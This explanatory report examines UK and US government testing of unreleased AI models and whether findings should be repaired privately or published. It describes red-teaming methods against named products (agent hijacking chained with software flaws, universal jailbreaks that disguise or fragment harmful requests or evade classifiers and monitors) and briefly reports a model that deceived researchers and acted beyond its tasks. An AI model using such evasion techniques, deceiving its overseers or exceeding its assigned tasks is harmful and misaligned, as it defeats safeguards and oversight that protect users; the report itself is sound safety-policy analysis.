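# Private Repair or Public Disclosure: What Government Testing of Unreleased AI Models Is For

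## What do government testers do before a model is released, and who sees the results?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. The companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier models, do most of this testing themselves. Since about the start of 2024, government teams in Britain and the United States have done some of it too, mostly under voluntary agreements with the companies. The government teams focus on large-scale dangers, such as a model that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons. They also test safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as trained refusals or input and output filters.

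People who follow this work disagree about what testers should do with their findings. Some think a government team does the most good by reporting flaws to the developer privately, so that the developer fixes them before launch. Others think the findings should be public, so that lawmakers, buyers, investors and researchers can use them in their own decisions about the models.

### The two institutes and their agreements

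The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government launched it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. Its founding document, the department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission of minimising surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. AISI is not a regulator and takes no responsibility for release decisions, so a company can release a model even if AISI's results are worrying.

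Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), and NIST's official page for the center is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center published nearly all of its work so far under the older names.

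*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. It also reported that in November 2026 CAISI had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

Five developers have agreements with CAISI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, in August 2024. Under the terms announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after release. It also planned to work closely with the British institute, AISI, to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated the earlier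 partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. AISI has its own arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model and relies on the goodwill of developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Its access also depends on the goodwill of the US government and can easily lapse. When Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models on 22 September 2026, the White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep them from AISI until American officials had finished their own tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays that account from Politico, along with a senior US official's explanation that "they're American companies". By 11 October the White House had reversed its position, according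 to reports in The Telegraph summarised in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

### What the testers receive and what they do with it

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, as NIST confirmed in May 2026. Testers can then find out what a model could do for a user who gets around its safeguards. If they had only the ordinary public version and it refused to write code for breaking into a computer, they would learn that a safeguard worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the code.

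To test the safeguards themselves, testers need them switched on, and it helps to know how they work. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) non-public tools and details of their safeguards for this purpose, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, is the fullest official description of the tests. The least resource-intensive method is an automated question set, in which the model answers questions on, say, laboratory procedure and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. Agent tests are more demanding, because the model is given tools and has to carry out a task in many steps. AISI often uses a "capture the flag" exercise, where the agent must break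 into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get harmful help from the model. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as a search engine.

Time is short before a launch, so AISI planned to test in tiers. Automated tests would come first and take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up. If they showed a notable jump in ability, staff would spend another week or two probing the model by hand and devising new attacks. A serious jump would lead to full red-teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which could take several weeks. In 2024 AISI described this scheme as an ideal it was still working towards.

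Testing can prove that a model is able to do something, but a failed test is weaker evidence that it can't, because another user with better prompts, better tools or more patience might succeed. AISI conceded in the same document that it had a long way to go before it could claim to be finding the limits of what a model can do.

### Flaws and abilities

Testing produces two sorts of result, and much of the argument over publication turns on the difference between them.

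A vulnerability finding is a specific flaw in a model, its safeguards or the surrounding software that someone could exploit. CyberScoop reported an example from NIST's work with OpenAI, in which two weaknesses in an OpenAI agent could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites. OpenAI is responsible for a flaw like this, and its engineers can stop the attack by changing the software.

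A capability finding measures what a model can do. In spring 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had completed one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish, only the second model to do so. There is nothing to patch, because the model is working as its makers intended, and the same skill helps defenders check their networks for holes. OpenAI could respond by strengthening the safeguards, restricting who may use the model or delaying its release. But much of the useful response is up to the people who run hospitals, banks and power grids, who need to know what attackers will soon be able to do.

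Dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards often matter much more in combination than separately. The AI Safety Institute (2024) reported an early example of both from tests the year before. Language models' accuracy on a set of 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. In separate work with the company Faculty AI, basic prompting broke a model's safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block) took only a couple of hours. Repairing the safeguards deals with half of the problem, since the model still has the knowledge.

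### Who might read a finding

The developer is usually the first party outside government to learn the results. Other government agencies may learn them as soon or sooner, because CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across the US government, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. Some results also go to selected partners. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share what they learned. In June 2026, President Trump issued Executive Order 14409 to set up classified assessments of models' cyber abilities. The order would let officials share those assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The wider audiences are the legislature and the public.

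"Private" can therefore mean that only the developer has a result, that other agencies have it, or that chosen partners have it. If only the developer knows of a flaw, it may fix the flaw without any minister or security official learning that it existed. If an assessment is classified, the findings may stay inside government, where they don't help the developer repair the model. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), noted that the order's wording could leave developers with limited insight into how the government evaluates their models.

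Legislators are not guaranteed access to the results. Neither of NIST's two announcements mentions giving them to Congress, and the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Companies sometimes publish information themselves. In September 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the security improvements that had followed from CAISI's work. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft likewise promised to share what it learns. Such posts are useful, but the company chooses what to describe and how.

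NIST stated in May 2026 that CAISI had "completed more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models. Some secondary reports wrongly describe these as 40 published evaluations. NIST's list of CAISI's public output shows fewer than a dozen evaluations of named models, even counting work from after May 2026, so most of CAISI's evaluations have not been made public.

### What the institutes say the testing is for

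Three official statements set out the purpose of the work:

- **AISI, February 2024.** The AI Safety Institute wanted its evaluations to serve as an early warning and to help governments and companies make better decisions. It aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, holding back proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It would keep the details of its methods confidential, and it would not declare any system safe.
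- **AISI, October 2024.** The AI Security Institute listed four benefits of independent testing: checking companies' claims about their models, helping developers make systems safer, advancing the science of evaluation, and keeping government informed and prepared.
- **CAISI, May 2026.** According to NIST, the agreements support information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of what AI can do and how international competition stands. The announcement contains no commitment to publish results.

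Each aim is reasonable, and one piece of work often serves several of them, but they can conflict, as they can when AISI checks companies' claims. AISI argued in October 2024 that an independent check supports public confidence because the tester has no stake in the result. However, the public can gain confidence only from a check it hears about, and a useful check will sometimes contradict the company. AISI would then have to publish an unwelcome result about a developer whose cooperation it needs for the next model.

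Repairing a model can also conflict with measuring it, even when nobody proposes to publish anything. Engineers need to know how testers found a weakness in order to fix it, but AISI keeps its methods confidential because a developer who knew the tests could tune a model to pass them. Sharing more detail with a developer is likely to improve the repair, but it also makes the same test less informative the next time it is used.

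For CAISI, the more likely conflict is between informing the government and improving products. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, where officials can draw on secret knowledge of real threats. The results may be very useful for briefing the government but hard to share with a software team that lacks security clearances.

Neither institute has said which aim comes first when the two conflict. The 2023 founding paper committed AISI to share its findings "appropriately" with policymakers, regulators, companies, international partners and the public, but left open who decides what is appropriate. The phrase "a select portion" also leaves this open. An outsider who finds no report on a particular model cannot tell whether the testers found nothing, whether a repair is under way, or whether someone decided to keep the result private.

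## What has private repair achieved so far?

The two institutes publish little about the flaws they report, so most of what outsiders know about private repair comes from the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a blog post about it on 12 September 2025. OpenAI has since described more government tests in its system cards, the safety reports it releases with new models.

### The ChatGPT Agent attack

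ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, including on websites where the user is logged in. CAISI had early access to it, which helped the team understand the system's architecture. CAISI later tested the released version and found the two weaknesses described earlier, which could have let an attacker take over the agent.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent looked useless to an attacker at first because other protections blocked their use. CAISI got past those protections by combining the weaknesses with agent hijacking, which means hiding instructions in material an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the weaknesses.

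CAISI reported the attack to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. This is the best-documented success of private repair, because it involved a named team, a specific flaw and a quick fix. However, the fix came after OpenAI released the product in July 2025. CAISI did this work in the same month, so users were probably exposed for a few weeks at most. OpenAI did not say whether anyone else had found the flaws in that time.

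Accounts differ on who first underestimated the problem. OpenAI wrote that CAISI initially thought the flaws were unexploitable, while CyberScoop attributed that view to OpenAI's own engineers. CyberScoop's version would strengthen the case for outside testing, because it would mean that government testers had corrected the developer's mistake. But CyberScoop was summarising OpenAI's post, so the post is the more reliable source.

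### Biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

AISI's work with OpenAI was longer and more collaborative. It began in May 2025 and ran through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Some of the testing came before each launch, and work on ChatGPT Agent's safeguards continued after its release. The aim was to find universal jailbreaks (attacks that work across a wide range of harmful requests) that could bypass the safeguards against helping people with biological weapons.

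OpenAI gave AISI much more than an ordinary user would have:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not yet released, and versions of its models with some guardrails removed
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for dangerous content
- the ability to switch off some protections and test the others separately, with OpenAI's system for banning suspicious accounts disabled

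A tester who can read a monitor's reasoning can see why an attack failed and adjust the next one. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again.

AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software, correct how it enforced its policies, or retrain the classifiers that detect harmful content. AISI also found gaps in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out unchecked, and OpenAI made various changes to close them. OpenAI did not give a date for each repair or say whether every report led to one.

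OpenAI also reported that AISI thought the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger during the work. By the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and developing one set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

The number of reports is a poor measure of the danger to the public, though. OpenAI noted that some of these failures would have been much harder for malicious users to discover without AISI's access and expertise. This is a good reason to give testers privileged access, but it also means that criminals were not about to exploit all of the dozen reported failures.

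### A redesign at Anthropic

Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a defence system that spots and blocks jailbreaks. They tested several versions before Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they continued to find vulnerabilities after deployment. Anthropic gave the institutes early versions of the classifiers, models with different levels of protection, documents on the safeguards' design, and live access to the classifiers' scores. At critical stages the teams were in daily contact.

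Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several kinds of attack and the company's responses. Some attacks included false statements that misled the classifiers, and Anthropic patched those weaknesses. Others disguised harmful text or broke it into harmless-looking pieces, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering. The testers also built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards when it published the post.

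One finding had a larger effect. The testers developed a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from Anthropic's standard detection methods. A small variation might still have worked if Anthropic had blocked only that particular attack, so the company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness.

This is probably the strongest evidence that government testers can change how a company designs its defences. But Anthropic did not publish how long the redesign took, how much harder the new system was to break, or whether the testers found this flaw before or after launch. NIST's brief statement on the work doesn't include these details either.

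### What OpenAI's 2026 system cards add

The 2026 cases all concern testing before launch, and most of them are about safeguards against cyberattacks. They are less flattering to everyone involved.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. AISI tested it beforehand and developed a universal jailbreak in about 10 hours. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak got prohibited help on about 78% of the harmful requests OpenAI supplied. OpenAI published this result in the model's system card but did not describe a specific fix for the jailbreak.

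OpenAI was more explicit about jailbreaks from its own red-teaming campaign. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking one of the model's monitors and found six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that these were "not blocking and will be remediated", meaning it would launch the model first and fix them later. It argued that the monitor is only one layer of defence, and that the company could still detect and ban people who got past it. That may well be right, but the case shows that a developer can learn of a serious flaw before launch and decide, reasonably or not, to release the model anyway.

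In CAISI's test of GPT-5.3-Codex, experts used the model to find previously unknown bugs in other people's software, and the plan was to report them to the owners. Testing a model's abilities can therefore make other products safer even when the model itself has nothing to patch. OpenAI did not report how many bugs CAISI found or how many the owners have fixed.

GPT-5.5 followed in April 2026. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI to check had a configuration problem, so AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI published the same account. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that other outside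 testers had found, but this did not test AISI's jailbreak.

AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its launch in summer 2026, some of them within hours. OpenAI reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them before release, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card. AISI expected more red-teaming to uncover similar jailbreaks.

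In these cases AISI clearly gave OpenAI useful information before launch, but it is much less clear that the public got a secure product as a result. Even the government testers did not know whether GPT-5.5 was secure when it was released.

### Has a government finding delayed or changed a release?

There are two possible examples of private repair, both from summer 2026, but neither is a simple case of testers finding a flaw and a company delaying release until it had fixed the problem.

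Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed the US government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI first gave a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners and released the models more broadly later. OpenAI did not name any finding behind the request, so it is hard to tell whether a CAISI test result prompted it or whether officials were worried about the models' cyber abilities in general.

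The other is Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026, after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to it over concerns about a jailbreak. It was the first such order to an AI company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic complained that officials had given it "only" verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software. Anthropic also argued that other available models could do the same.

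Anthropic trained a new filter to block such requests, and the government let the company restore worldwide access after two weeks. The filter also rejects ordinary programmers' harmless tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

Government action caused this repair, but the repair is weak evidence for voluntary testing. The government used an order, and Anthropic understood that somebody had shared the jailbreak with officials, so CAISI may not have found it. The evidence was also disputed because it was verbal, whereas in 2025 testers and engineers exchanged detailed reports for months. An engineer who gets only a spoken description of an attack will have trouble reproducing it and checking the fix.

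OpenAI's two best-known delays of 2026 seem to have come from inside the company. In August it slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra after its own evaluations could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a real security incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

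In late September OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Gangwar's (2026) summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks during internal testing. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also presented the decision as OpenAI's own. AISI or CAISI may have tested the model too, but these accounts contain no evidence that either of them stopped its release.

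### Do the repairs last?

How much private repair achieves depends on the kind of flaw. A weakness in conventional software, like those in ChatGPT Agent, often has a definite cause that an engineer can remove. Jailbreaks are harder to eliminate because there are so many ways to phrase or disguise a request. Blocking one jailbreak may leave a similar one that works just as well.

The best evidence on jailbreaks is in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The prohibited information it obtained with these jailbreaks was about as accurate as that from a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

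In some cases, though, the attacks had become much more difficult. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the older system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but needed a new method and more than seven hours to break the newer one, roughly a fortyfold increase in effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

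This is real progress, but the result doesn't show what happened to one product after a round of repairs, because AISI did not name the systems and they may have come from different companies. Biological misuse is also among the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI found much more limited progress for some other systems, for other types of harmful request, and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A developer can't patch a copy that someone has already downloaded, and a user can remove its safeguards cheaply.

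AISI needed about 10 hours to break the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and six hours to break those of GPT-5.5 in April. A skilled team could therefore still break a leading model's cyber safeguards in about a working day that spring. The tests involved different models, requests and standards for success, so these times are not evidence that safeguards were getting worse or had stopped improving.

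A safeguard that takes seven or ten hours to break can still stop most of the people who would misuse the model. UK AISI argued that strong safeguards are valuable because they delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get. Defenders can use that time to prepare. An attacker who has to spend hours trying different methods on a company's servers also gives the company more chances to notice.

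Later tests by outsiders suggest that some safeguards have become expensive to defeat. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Anthropic's Fable 5 or for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which belongs to a model family in which AISI had found jailbreaks before launch. xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to jailbreak.

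The results for GPT-5.6 are compatible. AISI's testers are specialists, and they attacked the safeguards before OpenAI had finished repairing them. FAR.AI then had more trouble with the released model, which is encouraging, but without a test of the same attacks before and after the repairs, outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference came from the repairs.

OpenAI now does some of this retesting itself. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it checked that the model resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing periods. This is useful because a change made for another reason can easily make an old jailbreak work again. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

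That comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company built its fixed set of jailbreak tests from attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to do badly. To see whether Astra had learned more than the particular attacks used in its training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model it had kept out of training, and Astra still did well. But these are OpenAI's own tests, and an expert team with time to invent new attacks is harder to withstand.

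### How much credit do the testers deserve?

The developers' accounts deserve some credence. OpenAI published AISI's successful attacks on OpenAI's products and admitted that AISI had been unable to check the repairs to GPT-5.5, which a company that wanted only to look good could have left out. But OpenAI and Anthropic both benefit from appearing to be responsible partners of government, and they chose which cases to describe. OpenAI also wrote the public account of AISI's favourable verdict on the company's biological safeguards.

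A bigger problem is that the public has details of repairs from only a handful of CAISI's 40 or more evaluations. Some of the others may have led to unannounced repairs, and some may have revealed flaws that the developer left alone and had little reason to publicize.

Even a complete list of repairs would not show how much the government testers contributed, because others were also working on the safeguards. OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing in three campaigns. Anthropic pays members of the public to report flaws. UK AISI itself attributed the progress in safeguards to better training methods and extra monitoring by several companies, and to faster discovery and repair of jailbreaks. Any of these might have produced much of the improvement without a government institute.

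FAR.AI's ranking could lead readers to give the institutes too much credit. The two companies with the strongest results, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements with CAISI long before Google DeepMind and xAI did. The longer collaboration may have made the difference, but a company that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to invite outsiders to test them, and Google DeepMind has its own arrangement with AISI. AISI found that differences in robustness usually reflected how much effort a company had put into its defences.

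There is stronger evidence that private repair has fixed individual flaws than that it has made models safer overall. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent quite likely led to a repair that OpenAI would otherwise have made later or not at all. The attack combined conventional hacking with agent hijacking in a way that OpenAI called novel, and OpenAI's existing protections had not stopped it. Anthropic said directly that the government testers' jailbreak prompted its redesign. Nobody has measured how much harm these changes prevented.

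Developers could make the estimate less speculative by recording how many of the flaws that government testers reported were already known to their own staff. The case for outside testing would be much stronger if staff had missed most of the flaws than if the government had mainly confirmed what they already knew. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave that figure in its account of the 2025 work.

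## Why might confidentiality make testing do more good?

OpenAI fixed the ChatGPT Agent attack within one business day of CAISI's private report, but the company might have acted just as fast after a public report. To show that confidentiality itself does some good, its defenders have to explain what would have gone worse if the testers had published. Their several answers support very different amounts of secrecy.

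### Helping attackers

Criminals can read public reports too. If testers publish a working jailbreak before the developer has blocked it, anyone can copy it.

US officials may have had this in mind in June 2026, when they told CAISI to pause its public reports. The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House commented publicly on the story but did not give a reason for the pause.

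The tests themselves might also help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggested that detailed cyberattack benchmarks (standard tasks that measure a model's skill) could give attackers "a roadmap for evaluating or improving their own systems".

The best objection is that most findings don't contain instructions that an attacker could follow. Nobody could learn how to carry out a real cyberattack from a report that a model completed a simulated one. Criminals also can't attack a model before its release, so if the developer repairs a flaw before launch, a report published on launch day gives criminals little to use.

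However, a new model often shares its safeguards with older ones. The government testers attacked Anthropic's classifiers on several models. A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers on an unreleased model may well get past those on models already released. This is a good reason to withhold the working attack, but a much weaker reason to hide that testers found one.

### An invented example

The strength of the attacker argument depends on how much publication increases the danger and how much it speeds up the repair. The invented numbers below show how these effects trade off.

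Suppose a few criminals have already found a flaw in a released model. While the flaw stays unpublished, they cause 0.1 incidents a week. If testers publish it, more criminals exploit it and the rate rises to 2 a week. But customers also complain, so the developer finishes the repair in 2 weeks instead of 8.

- Private handling costs 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 incidents.
- Publication costs 2 × 2 = 4 incidents.

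Private handling is clearly better here. But if the developer feels no pressure and delays the repair, each extra week adds another 0.1 incidents. At 40 weeks, private handling has led to 4 incidents, as many as publishing on the first day. If the repair takes longer than that, the testers would have done better to publish immediately.

Confidentiality therefore needs a deadline. The break-even point is the repair time after publication multiplied by the factor by which publication raises the incident rate, here 2 weeks × 20, or 40 weeks. If more criminals had already found the flaw and were causing 0.5 incidents a week, it would fall to 8 weeks. Real testers won't know either the repair time or the factor, so they should set the deadline well short of their best guess at the break-even point and bring it forward if they see signs of attacks. A deadline also puts some of the pressure on the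 developer that publication would have, since the developer knows when the report is coming out.

The argument that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker once the flaw is fixed. A company that runs a model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, so a description of the old flaw is little use to criminals. Jailbreaks are a partial exception, because a detailed account of a blocked one could help someone find a variation that still works. Testers can address this by checking the repair against similar attacks before publishing, or by leaving out the details.

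Now suppose that nobody can fix the flaw, because it is in an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Publication then can't speed up a repair. At the same rates, there would be 5.2 incidents a year if the flaw is kept secret and 104 if it is published, so secrecy seems better indefinitely.

But this leaves out what other people can do. Suppose organisations using the model respond to publication by adding their own protections, which take 4 weeks to set up and then cut the rate to 0.05 incidents a week. With full publication, there are 8 incidents in those 4 weeks, and the total falls below the total under silence only after 156 weeks, or three years. If the testers instead publish a warning that names the model and the danger but leaves out the attack, the rate might rise only to 0.2 a week before it falls. There would then be 0.8 incidents in the first 4 weeks,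 and the total would fall below the total under silence after 12 weeks.

Such a warning helps when the flaw endangers the model's own users, as agent hijacking does. It helps less when criminals can strip the safeguards from their own copies, because other people's filters won't stop them. In that case, the warning is useful only to the extent that possible victims can prepare.

For an open-weight model, private repair is most valuable before release, when the developer can still change every copy. The White House finished a voluntary framework for pre-release testing in August 2026, but it excludes open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

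### Deeper access and franker conversations

Developers may also show testers more when they expect the findings to stay private. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, mostly at the research organisation GovAI, explain why in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They studied independent evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Government testing is different, but the company's incentives are similar.

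Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a review entirely secret may make developers more willing to host one, because it lowers the risk of embarrassment and legal trouble. The legal risk is real. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report on the breach. When reviews are voluntary, companies can avoid these risks by refusing, which could reduce both the number of companies that take part and the depth of access they allow.

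Confidentiality may also make staff more candid. Employees sometimes tell on-site reviewers about concerns they haven't raised with their managers. An engineer who expects such a remark to appear in a public report will probably be more careful about what they say.

Developers' behaviour fits this argument, though they have mostly not made it themselves. Anthropic gave government testers a record of known vulnerabilities and its specific lists of prohibited requests. It probably would not have shared these if it had expected the testers to publish them. But Anthropic never said that the testers had to keep their findings confidential as a condition, and it later described several of the flaws itself.

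Governments have come closer to arguing that confidentiality makes testing do more good. The British government said in a written answer that AISI's close collaboration with industry "enables information-sharing to mitigate risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, 2026). President Trump's June 2026 order requires confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property protections for the models that companies submit.

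Charnock and colleagues themselves give the best reply. If a review is secret, they argue, outsiders can't judge its quality and the developer faces no public pressure to deal with serious problems. They think developers will largely have to accept the risk of embarrassment, because the purpose of a review is to give outsiders assurance. They recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would see each report first and could remove narrowly defined sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control, so the developer could not cut a finding just because it was unflattering.

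This would protect trade secrets without hiding the results. Some companies might still refuse, but Anthropic's chief executive promised evaluators ongoing access after one group, METR, published flaws in the company's internal monitoring.

### Testers who can't insist

AISI has no legal power to demand a model, so a developer that disliked its reports could stop cooperating. This argument is separate from the one about candour because it would apply even if the testers needed only the model.

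British ministers have suggested that AISI's early access to models depends on its standing with developers. One told Parliament that AISI is "very well respected by developers. That is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. The minister did not say that critical reports would damage this respect, which may come from AISI's technical skill rather than its discretion.

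In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it had Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. AI minister Kanishka Narayan declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, so even the list of tested models remained confidential. He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

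American testers also depend on companies' consent. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a leading role in the new US testing programme, wants access to all AI models. But the programme is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

This argument would justify too much secrecy. Testers need a developer's cooperation more when its models are more important, and worse findings are more likely to offend the developer. Testers would therefore have the strongest reason to stay silent about the results that matter most to everyone else.

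Testers also have more bargaining power than the argument suggests, because developers get free expert help and can tell customers that a government examined their product. AISI already uses the same work both privately and publicly. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI uses its findings in its daily work with companies, while the report gives industry and researchers shared evidence. But AISI left out the names of the systems, which may have made developers more willing to accept publication.

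Parliament could remove much of the problem by giving AISI a legal right of access. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Even with a legal right, AISI would still depend partly on goodwill, because a company could hand over a model as the law required but stop holding the weekly meetings that helped AISI and OpenAI improve the biological safeguards.

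### Keeping the tests useful

The AI Safety Institute keeps its methods confidential so that developers can't tune their models to the tests. A developer might even train a model to fail the specific questions on a test of dangerous abilities without removing the abilities themselves.

Questions can leak during testing as well as through publication. When testers use a model on a developer's servers, the developer could record everything they type. The AI Security Institute has suggested guarantees that developers won't log the tests.

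A commentary in Semafor objected that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests for car safety. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because a developer that trains a model on a fixed set of questions may get a model that does well only on those questions. A medicine can't be trained to pass its trial. A carmaker can design a car for a crash test, but if the test is realistic, the car will also protect people in similar crashes.

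Even so, outsiders cannot check whether a secret test measures what the testers think it measures. AISI has partly addressed this by publishing Inspect, the software it uses to run its tests. It could also describe the kinds of task it uses and release questions once it has replaced them.

In any case, this argument covers the questions and methods, not the results. AISI can publish a score without showing anyone the test.

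### Secret knowledge of threats

Governments know things about hostile states and criminal groups that private testers don't. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tries to work out, step by step, how a model's abilities could lead to real harm, and it said in 2024 that this often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. If officials built a test from intelligence about one group's methods, publishing it could show that group what the government knew.

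The United States has taken this argument furthest. Its June 2026 order classifies both the cyber tests and the threshold for counting as a "covered frontier model", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA applies this label through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) quotes him as saying that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label. He is objecting that the process is unfair to developers, who would normally be expected to benefit from confidentiality.

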